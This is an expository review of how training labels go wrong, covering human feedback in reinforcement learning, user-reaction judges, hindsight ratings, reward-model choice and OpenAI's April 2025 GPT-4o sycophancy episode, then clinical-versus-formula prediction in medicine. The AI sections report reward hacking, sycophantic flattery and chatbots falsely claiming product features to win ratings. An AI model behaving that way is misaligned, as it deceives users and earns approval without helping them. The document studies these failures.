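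Human labels did worse than program labels after the final round of labeling, when training continued for another 310,000 steps without new labels. Over that period, performance was 0.61 with human labels and 0.96 with program labels for standing, 0.80 and 0.91 for walking, and 0.53 and 0.60 for running. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggled to guide the figure once its movements were close to the target. The figure may also have been exploiting errors in the reward model, which nobody was correcting any more. In one example, the figure that people had trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground.

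Agreement between raters didn't predict these results well. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round, when human labels did best relative to the program's, to 0.45 in the last. Training on only the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement gave a score of 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.87 for a random 100. It was also worse for standing, but slightly better for running. Training on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst score on every task, so agreement was some indication of quality, but selecting for it usually didn't help.

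### When users can't see the result

Raters in the walking experiment could see the whole result on screen. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used simulated users to test what happens when raters can't. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a judge selected which of those attempts the model would be trained on that night. Kongsilp ran this process 127 times, for up to a year.

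Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the user knew how well a purchase matched the request. When the judge used the true match score, the model's average test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved for several days, then declined and never recovered in runs that lasted a year.

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to judge attempts from users' reactions. An early version scored politeness as approval. One user who wanted loafers and got nothing left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the model gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five runs with this version trained on similar messages on the first night, and their scores fell to 3 or below the next day.

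A later version accepted only clear verdicts on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with the true score. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10 percent of their lessons were failures. The cause is unknown. These runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge used the true score.

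Kongsilp then used the same reaction reader in τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Success depends on changes to a database that the simulated customers never see, and they often sincerely thanked the model for work it had done wrongly. As a result, 80 percent of the conversations that the reader accepted as lessons were failures. The larger of the two models tested completed 23 percent of test tasks at the start and 4 percent after 30 days. The data-processing inequality implies that a better reader could not have recovered information the customers never had.

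In airline tasks, approval was even a sign of failure. Before any training, the reader detected approval after 6 percent of completed tasks and 30 percent of failed ones. Some airline tasks required the model to refuse a request, which may explain why approval was so rare after completed tasks.

Misleading customer reactions don't explain the whole decline on τ²-bench, because training on true outcomes also reduced the larger model's overall success rate, from 23 to 13 percent. Training on customers' reactions reduced it to 4 percent, but with three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 percent was not statistically significant. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where the final success rate was 2 percent with customers' reactions and 35 percent with true outcomes. The WebShop results also depend on how Kongsilp designed the simulated users. The guide used to train the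 later reader included an example almost identical to the message that the earlier reader had misread.

Wrong labels did far more damage in WebShop than in the walking experiment. Of 20 runs that relied on a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. The training methods probably explain much of the difference. Metcalf and colleagues fitted a reward model to 100 comparisons per round, so mistakes in opposite directions could partly cancel. Kongsilp trained the model to copy accepted attempts, and there were at most six on the first night. The model learned the same mistake from all the polite messages, finishing without buying anything, and its failed attempts then became candidates for the next night's training.

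### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

If people rate badly because they can't see the result, developers could show it to them first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with simulated consequences. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

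Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, s is the state of the world, and EU(s, z) is the expected utility of what the user then does. Foresight value uses b, the user's own beliefs about the world. Hindsight value uses W, the predictions of a world model that hasn't seen the conversation. A chatbot can increase foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but it can increase hindsight value only by leading the user to better decisions.

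Liang and colleagues prove that, as people see further into the future, their comparisons approach those they would make if they knew everything that followed. If each step matters γ times as much as the one before, and utility per step varies by at most Δ, whatever happens after N steps can change the comparison by at most γ^(N+1)Δ/(1−γ). This limit doesn't account for errors in simulating the events people do see.

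In the main setting, a shop's chatbot knew the prices and features of three products, and a customer needed one particular feature. The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, who talked to the chatbot and then bought a product or left. For ordinary feedback, Llama compared the service at two such shops straight away. For hindsight feedback, it first learned whether the product it had bought had the feature it needed. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller chatbots, and repeated the experiment with restaurants and online courses.

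A customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and, for a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one set of results, a chatbot trained on ordinary feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, so at least 71 percent of customers must have bought something unsuitable. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback had a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. When a simulated customer wanted a television that could play 3D films, a chatbot trained on ordinary feedback claimed that all three options could, and the customer bought the cheapest. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that the cheapest one's specifications didn't mention 3D.

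Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who each completed one shopping task. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on ordinary feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (percent) | 64 | 23 |

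A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots. Those ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). With 100 people in each group, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07. The difference between them is only just significant if both are positive, so this is suggestive evidence that training on a label made it less valid.

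People evaluated the chatbots in this study, but Llama supplied the training labels. In a separate check, Llama's preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, though a perfect match on ten scenarios could easily happen even if the true agreement rate were only 80 percent.

Simulated consequences also include only what the simulator can predict. In this experiment, success depended on one feature and a price, both listed in a table. A real television can break after a month, and a real course can turn out to be useless to employers. Seeing the consequences of one choice doesn't show what would have followed from the others. One hindsight-trained chatbot told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model had them too. The $950 model met the customer's requirement, so seeing the outcome didn't reveal that there was a cheaper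 option.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small study, collected real delayed ratings from eight people. They rated conversations with chatbots, then rated them again when a related email suggested they might have acted on the advice. For the 71 conversations with both ratings, the second came an average of 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed 40 times and fell in 32 of those cases. One person had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed.

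The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and none of the other four qualities analysed changed significantly. The study had no comparison group, and repeated surveys may themselves have made people more critical. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, so it is still unknown whether real hindsight improves training.

### Choosing a reward model

Developers often have to choose among several reward models for training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and training made its top choice more likely than a lower-ranked answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer. The best copy's score implies that it would beat the original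 model in about 55 percent of votes. Four copies scored slightly below the original.

The best predictor of a copy's popularity was how often its reward model had picked the answer that people preferred in earlier Arena comparisons. How accurately a reward model ranked 20 language models overall predicted almost nothing. Scores on RewardBench, an established test of reward models, correlated negatively with the later votes. Predictions improved, reaching a correlation of 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any area.

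With nine reward models, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The researchers also tried many measures, so the strongest correlation is probably partly due to chance.

The later result in this experiment is also a human preference, collected on the same website as the labels. If voters favour confident answers, a reward model with the same bias will do well on the test and produce a popular model, whether or not its answers help anyone. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the later votes for style, the reward models' accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes slightly less well, while their accuracy at recognising correct answers predicted them as well as before.

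Frick and colleagues also tested reward models directly on correctness, by having them pick the best of up to 32 answers. On programming problems, many of the reward models eventually picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew. A larger set was more likely to include a correct program, but also more likely to include a faulty one that the reward model overrated.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

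On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI published no measurements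 that separate the effects of these changes, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The trial therefore had the same weakness as the new reward, since both depended heavily on whether people liked the answers at the time. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision. Its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give long-term satisfaction more weight.

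*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love Reactions" from users. Messages that earned them often included an affectionate goodbye. With the strongest training, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the model sometimes repeated the word.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives a likely explanation, based on another chatbot in public use. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. They also often leave a clarifying question unrated and rate the answer that follows, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. The model's predictions agreed well with a separate reward model on which versions of the chatbot were better. But the developers found the predictions too easy to exploit as a direct reward, and now use them only to help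 rank candidate answers.

Signals from users' actions can have similar problems. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that users copy an answer only if they like it and have a reason to copy it. Suppose users like 60 percent of answers containing code and 80 percent of explanations, but copy half of the code answers they like and only 5 percent of the explanations they like. They will copy 30 percent of all code answers and 4 percent of all explanations. Training a model to get its answers copied would then encourage it to write code when an explanation would have been better.

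### Training on later outcomes

Some researchers are trying to replace immediate reactions with later evidence. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single positive reaction. Developers can then see when training increases one behaviour but reduces another, and reward or penalise each separately.

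*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to make forecasts using only information from before the forecast date, then rewards them according to what later happened. Another language model may help determine the outcome, but it can use evidence that didn't exist when the forecast was made, so it does more than give a second opinion on the same facts. The method works only for questions that events eventually settle, which excludes many requests people make to chatbots.

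Successful outcomes can also be too rare to learn from. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) had language models run a simulated business and tested whether they earned more than an earlier reference run. One model succeeded only 4.2 percent of the time. If training compares four independent attempts at that success rate, all four will fail 84 percent of the time, and a reward based only on success will not distinguish between them. With a newer model and more detailed instructions, the success rate rose to 37.5 percent. At that rate, all four attempts would fail about 15 percent of the time. Feedback labels could help in those cases if raters can tell which attempt came closest to succeeding.

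## Clinical judgments checked against what happened to patients

Hospitals often learn what happened to a patient, while companies that run chatbots seldom learn what a user did with an answer. A patient's file records a doctor's diagnosis, risk rating or decision to admit alongside later operations and readmissions, and researchers can link it to death registers. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) linked the records of 391,018 psychiatric admissions of US veterans to the National Death Index to find which patients died by suicide within a year.

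A drawback of such records is that doctors act on their judgments, so what a patient's file shows depends partly on what a doctor decided to do.

### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people. An expert weighs the facts informally, sometimes after discussing the case with colleagues, while a formula combines them by a fixed procedure, which may be as simple as adding up points on a checklist (Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

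*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes two main conditions that Meehl set for a fair comparison of experts and formulas. Both should use the same information, and the formula should get no credit for fitting chance patterns in the cases used to build it. The studies he reviewed favoured formulas, and by 1965 he knew of only one that favoured experts. Another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, soon disputed that study, as Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

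The best-known comparison of formulas with expert judgment is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did so in 6 to 16 percent. *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* (Leclercq, Braeckman and colleagues, 2021) divides the 136 studies into 63 that favoured formulas, eight that favoured experts and 65 ties. Grove and Meehl's earlier statement that formulas are "almost invariably equal to or superior" is consistent with these figures, but it does not show how often the two were equal.

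A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 67 studies. Leclercq and colleagues report that formulas were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians in the 48 comparisons that met the meta-analysis's strictest standards. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell neurosis from psychosis using the results of a personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted a simple weighted sum that imitated their judgments. For 26 of the 29, this formula was more accurate than the psychologist, even though it was fitted without using the correct diagnoses. It kept the repeatable part of each psychologist's judgment and discarded the rest, which was apparently mostly noise.

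Experts might still notice patterns that a weighted sum can't represent. Dawes and colleagues report that researchers have looked for this by isolating the part of experts' judgments that was repeatable but not explained by a weighted sum, and that this part was unrelated to accuracy. The facts in these studies could all be written down as numbers, so the results don't rule out useful intuition about things that nobody had written down.

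The exceptions to the general pattern fit this explanation. In one study, a doctor in an intensive care unit made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the doctor had also examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. When experts have information that the formula lacks, their better predictions don't show that they are better at combining facts.

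### A more even contest in diagnosis

Doctors who diagnose patients in person usually have information that formulas lack, so formulas have less of an advantage in these cases. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. Each study applied a diagnostic rule and a doctor's judgment to the same patients, then compared both with a later test or follow-up.

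The studies contained 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in nine of those the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons. It missed fewer in the other two, but raised more false alarms in both.

Sanders and colleagues conclude that most differences came from how cautious each method was. For example, in two large studies of patients with a suspected clot in the lungs, doctors estimated each patient's risk, and the researchers counted any estimate under 15 percent as clearing the patient.

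| Patients in study | Method | Clots caught (percent) | Patients cleared (percent) | Cleared patients who had a clot (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,940 | Doctors | 69 | 68 | 3.1 |
| 7,940 | Wells score | 68 | 69 | 3.2 |
| 8,138 | Doctors | 71 | 67 | 3.0 |
| 8,138 | PERC rule | 96 | 24 | 1.3 |

The Wells score, which adds up points for signs and risk factors, performed almost exactly like the doctors. The PERC rule clears a patient only if no item on its checklist is present, so it caught nearly every clot but cleared few people. In the second study, the doctors' verdicts carried about 0.031 bits of information about whether a patient had a clot, compared with about 0.015 bits for the PERC rule. A hospital whose main concern is never to miss a clot could still reasonably prefer the PERC rule, because it misses fewer of them.

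The table also slightly understates how well the doctors did. A doctor who puts the risk of a lung clot at 10 percent would probably still order a scan, so many of the clots counted as missed would have been found. The doctors' percentage estimates also contained more information than the yes-or-no verdicts the researchers made from them.

Sanders and colleagues judged that 27 of the 31 studies in the review had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many, researchers applied the rule afterwards and may already have known who was ill, which would favour the rule. In others, the people who settled the final diagnosis may have known what the doctor first thought, which could favour the doctor.

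The psychiatrist Daniel Luchins argues in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (2012) that such studies leave out much of what clinicians do. He points out that researchers isolate a single decision with a few options, when the harder task may be to recognise that there is a decision to make. Clinicians also want to change what happens to a patient, and an accurate forecast of how long someone will live doesn't show what is making them ill.

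Luchins describes an attempt to help junior doctors decide which patients with a suspected heart attack needed the coronary care unit. The doctors had been admitting 90 percent of these patients. Researchers gave the doctors a card with a formula based on seven findings, took it away, and repeated the cycle over a year. The doctors' decisions improved after they heard about the card, before they received it, and stayed better after it was gone. Luchins thinks they had learned which signs to look for and didn't need the arithmetic. They may also have taken more care because they knew someone was studying their decisions.

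### What pathologists noticed and what they concluded

A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn separated the skill of looking for the right signs from the skill of combining them. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was untreatable when the patients had it. They scored each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then gave an overall rating of how severe the disease was. All the patients had died, so Einhorn could compare both kinds of rating with how long each patient had survived.

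Dawes reports that the overall ratings did not predict survival time. Their correlations with it were all close to zero, and some were in the wrong direction. But when Einhorn combined the scores for the separate features in a formula, the formula did predict survival. Dawes and colleagues describe the relationship as modest but statistically significant. Einhorn tested the formula after developing it, so the result did not come just from fitting chance patterns.

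The formula's only information about the slides came from the pathologists' own scores, so by the data-processing inequality, those scores must have contained information about survival. The pathologists had noticed features that mattered, but when they summarized those features, their overall ratings did not preserve that information in a usable form. The zero correlation rules out a linear relationship between the overall ratings and survival, but in principle there could have been a nonlinear one.

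The comparison somewhat favored the formula, because Einhorn fitted it to survival times while the pathologists were rating severity. A patient whose slide shows severe disease can still live for years for other reasons. If the pathologists had regularly found out how long their patients lived, they might have learned to weigh the features better. The study is therefore strong evidence that an expert's overall rating can fail to use what the expert saw, but weaker evidence that experts can't learn to do better.

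People who collect labels can apply this lesson by having raters score each feature separately, then combining the scores with a formula. Fitting the formula's weights requires outcome data. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature before they beat equal weights, or 135 to 180 patients for nine features. With fewer cases, or none, a plain sum of the scores can work well if people know whether a higher score on each feature predicts a better or worse outcome.

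Dawes gives an example from the selection of psychology students. The admissions committee's average rating correlated 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the students, while three facts from the application, weighted equally, correlated 0.48. The outcome was also a human rating, and the committee's figure is shaky because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

Luchins, who defends expert judgment and also cites the Hodgkin's study, has less faith in fitted formulas. He argues that when information is limited, people using simple rules of thumb can predict as well as a formula, and sometimes better, because a complicated formula may fit past cases too closely to work on new ones. He also stresses that someone has to know what to look for on a slide, which takes years of practice. Dawes, a leading critic of expert judgment, also considers knowing what to look for to be the experts'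 special skill.

### Forecasts of death and suicide

Some doctors give forecasts in days or as a percentage. These forecasts can be badly calibrated, and they can also have poor discrimination, meaning they fail to separate patients who will have the outcome from those who won't, or patients who will die soon from those who will live longer.

Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors in Chicago how long 468 terminally ill patients would live after referral to a hospice. Half of the patients died within 24 days. Christakis and Lamont counted a forecast as accurate if it was within a third of the actual survival time. By that measure, 20 percent of the forecasts were accurate, 63 percent were too optimistic and 17 percent were too pessimistic. On average, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3.

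That is very poor calibration, but doctors can still tell which patients will die sooner. In a review of eight studies by Paul Glare and colleagues (2003), covering 1,563 forecasts for people with terminal cancer, the median forecast was 42 days and the median survival was 29, but forecasts and survival had a rank correlation of 0.60. A hospice that knew its doctors' forecasts were too long could shorten them all and still use the doctors' ordering of patients.

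The main difficulty in predicting suicide attempts is discrimination, which means telling patients who will make an attempt from those who won't. Matthew Nock and colleagues (2022) had clinicians rate how likely each of 1,818 emergency department patients with psychiatric problems was to attempt suicide. Given one patient who later made an attempt and one who did not, the clinicians' ratings would rank the pair correctly about 67 percent of the time for attempts in the next month and 60 percent for attempts in the next six months. Guessing would give 50 percent. (Written as a decimal, this percentage is the area under the curve, or AUC.) A model that used patients' own answers to a questionnaire reached 76 percent at one month and 77 percent at six.

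The patients evidently knew things about their risk that the clinicians' ratings did not reflect. Some of the questionnaire model's advantage may also have come from weighting the answers better, since it had learned from outcomes and the clinicians had not. An AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so these figures do not measure calibration. The AUC would be the same if every clinician had rated every patient twice as likely to make an attempt.

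The evidence that formulas predict better than clinicians is less certain for deaths by suicide. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) combined 86 papers covering 106,902 suicides among about 20 million people. For each method, it compared the odds of suicide in the group classified as high-risk with the odds in the lower-risk group. The odds ratio was 4.7 for clinical judgment (95 percent interval 2.1 to 10.9) and 11.6 for machine learning (6.0 to 22.3), but the difference was not statistically significant.

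The comparison also doesn't meet Meehl's second condition. Corke and colleagues deliberately included models tested on the data used to build them and excluded later tests on new data. Where a paper reported several versions of one kind of model, they used the one with the highest ratio. Both choices probably make machine learning look better than it would be in a clinic.

Suicide is so rare that even a good forecast will usually be a low probability. In the cohort studies that Corke and colleagues combined, only 2.8 percent of the people classed as high-risk died by suicide. Kessler and colleagues' statistical model for veterans ranked a patient who died by suicide within a year above one who did not 74 percent of the time, and was right about 80 percent of the time over shorter periods. But among the 5 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk, only 1.2 percent died by suicide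 within a year.

A doctor who said that these patients had a 1.2 percent risk of suicide would be perfectly calibrated, even though 98.8 percent of them did not die by suicide. That risk is about four times the average of roughly three suicides per 1,000 admissions. Depending on the period, the same 5 percent of patients accounted for 22 to 32 percent of suicides. The model can help a hospital decide which patients a case manager should call regularly after they go home, even though it can't identify who will die.

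### A test for what the doctor knows

None of these comparisons shows whether a doctor who predicts less accurately than a formula still knows something the formula doesn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), by Alur, Laine and colleagues, gives an example in which the expert does. The outcome depends equally on two quantities, only one of which is recorded. The formula uses the exact value of the recorded quantity, while the expert sees both but judges only whether each is high or low. The formula can be much more accurate overall, but only the expert's forecast reflects the unrecorded quantity.

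Alur and colleagues therefore test whether the conditional mutual information between decision and outcome, given the recorded facts, is zero. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' actual decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions, and leave their outcomes alone.
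4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and find how often the swapped decisions have fewer errors than the real ones, with half of any ties included.

If doctors rely only on the recorded facts and some random variation, chance determines which of two patients with the same facts got which decision. Swapping the two decisions should then improve their match with the patients' outcomes as often as it worsens it. If the real decisions nearly always match the outcomes better than the swapped ones do, the doctors must have responded to something else related to the outcomes.

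Many swaps don't change the error count, because the doctor made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. The test depends entirely on the remaining pairs, in which one patient was admitted and the other sent home, and one did badly and the other did well. If the patient who did badly was the one admitted, a swap turns two correct decisions into two errors.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The recorded facts were the nine used in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, and included blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and whether the patient had fainted. The score runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines treat patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home. About 42 percent of the patients had a bad outcome,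 which meant they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

The doctors did poorly on accuracy. The last column, calculated from the other figures and the 42 percent base rate, shows how much information each method's decision gave about the outcome.

| Method | Admitted (percent) | Correct (percent) | Bad outcomes admitted (percent) | Others sent home (percent) | Bits |
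|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86 | 55 | 99 | 24 | 0.10 |
| Admit if score above 1 | 80 | 60 | 98 | 33 | 0.13 |
| Admit if score above 2 | 73 | 66 | 97 | 43 | 0.18 |
| Admit if score above 7 | 40 | 79 | 73 | 84 | 0.25 |

The last rule is the most accurate and the most informative, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, which no emergency department would accept. Admitting everyone who scores above 2 is a more realistic alternative. It would have sent home almost twice as many patients who could safely leave as the doctors did, but also slightly more who went on to have a bad outcome.

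The swap test nevertheless found that the doctors knew something the score did not:

| Pairs used | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In the first 1,000 pairs, the two patients matched exactly on all nine facts. Only 44 of those pairs could affect the result, and in 42 of them the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and sent the other one home. If the doctors had no information beyond the nine facts, each of the 44 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this favourable to the doctors would happen less than once in ten billion tries.

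Matching gets harder as the number of pairs grows, and 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the final row did not match exactly. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly finding expertise is at most

$$\alpha+\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\big]+\frac{1}{K+1}$$

where α is the chosen significance threshold, L is the number of pairs and K the number of times the coins are tossed, here 1,000. The quantity ε measures how far the worst-matched pair could be from a fair coin toss. It is zero when all pairs match exactly, but the guarantee weakens fast when they don't. With 500 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the middle term is 39 percent. Fortunately, the conclusion doesn't depend on the poorly matched pairs.

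A tiny p-value is strong evidence of an effect, but the effect can still be small. Randomly swapping the decisions in the 1,000 exact pairs would add about 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points, so the doctors' extra knowledge improved their accuracy only slightly. It may have mattered more to the few patients concerned.

The result means that no formula built on the same nine facts could reproduce everything in the doctors' decisions, but a formula that used more facts might. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which doctors can ask about. If that omission explains the result, a hospital could add blood thinner use to the score.

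Another possibility is that one of the three hospitals had sicker patients and also admitted people more readily. Admission decisions would then predict outcomes among matched patients even if no doctor could tell which of two similar patients at the same hospital was sicker. Matching patients only within each hospital would rule this out.

A more serious problem is that admission can affect the recorded outcome. A patient whose bleeding stopped at home is recorded as having needed no treatment, but a specialist might have performed a procedure on the same patient in the hospital. In the swap test, this would look like foresight by the emergency doctor. Alur and colleagues reply that a different doctor decides on procedures and that the data include readmissions, which reduces the problem. They acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that change outcomes.

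Failing to find expertise would be only weak evidence that the doctors have none. With only 100 pairs, the result for the same doctors narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test can also miss expertise when the records contain so many facts that hardly any two patients are alike. Analysts can then match patients on a formula's prediction and test whether the doctor's judgment adds anything to it.

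*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a way to work out when doctors' extra information can improve on an algorithm's predictions. The method finds groups of patients whom the algorithm can't tell apart, then checks whether doctors can distinguish between patients within each group. In an X-ray reading task, human judgment could improve on the algorithm for nearly 30 percent of patients, even though the algorithm was often better on average.

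### Patients whom nobody tested

In the bleeding study, researchers could find out what happened to every patient. But many diagnoses are discovered only if a doctor orders a test, so untested patients' outcomes are missing because of the judgment being studied.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model on the patients who were tested, then used it to estimate risk for all patients. The model rated many tested patients as very unlikely to benefit from the test, and their results confirmed this. It also rated some untested patients as high-risk.

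The doctors might have had good reasons not to test those patients, such as something they saw at the bedside that was missing from the model's data. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to the untested patients in the following weeks. Those with high predicted risk went on to have serious heart problems and to die at rates that suggest the doctors should have tested them. This evidence is less direct than a test result, but it is available for all patients, whether or not they were tested.

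To check whether more testing would have helped, the study used the fact that some shifts of emergency staff order more tests than others, and which shift a patient meets is largely luck. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during shifts that tested more people, but patients with a low predicted risk did not. So doctors were testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, and neither general caution nor a wish to save money can explain both errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

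However, comparisons between strict and lenient decision-makers can mislead unless everyone ranks patients equally well and differs only in the threshold they use. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022) found that radiologists diagnosing pneumonia in the US veterans' health system don't meet this condition. Radiologists there receive chest X-rays more or less at random, so over time each should see a similar mix of patients.

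The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists had differed only in caution, these would have missed fewer, so they must have differed in skill too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 130 patients, 90 of them correctly, and the second in 200 patients, 80 of them correctly. An analyst who assumed equal skill would treat the second radiologist's list as the first's plus 70 borderline patients, and would calculate that −10 of those 70 had pneumonia, which is impossible.

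Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill can explain 39 percent of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia. They suggest that less skilled radiologists diagnose it more often because missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person. A radiologist who can't easily tell the two apart is right to err on the side of diagnosis, so a high rate of positive labels can be a sensible response to having little information. Asking such a radiologist to diagnose fewer people would lead to more missed cases, and Chan and colleagues conclude that improving skill would do more good than imposing the same guideline on everyone.

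### Pain that the grades did not explain

Patients can report their own pain without a test. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale from 0 to 4. Many patients have more pain than their grade suggests, and this is particularly common among Black patients in the United States. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

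In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested another possibility, that the grades leave out something visible in the X-ray. They trained an AI system to predict how much pain patients reported, rather than to reproduce radiologists' grades, which would be the usual approach. They then tried it on patients who were not in the training data.

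The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the model's scores accounted for 43 percent. The scores also did better than the grades for patients with low incomes or less education, and they predicted pain better among patients in general. Since the model's only input was the X-rays, the images must have contained information about pain that the grades did not. Training a system to copy the grades would not have rewarded it for learning that information, however many X-rays were used.

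Models trained on a less diverse set of patients explained less of the difference, which suggests that whatever the grades leave out is easier to learn from patients who have more of it.

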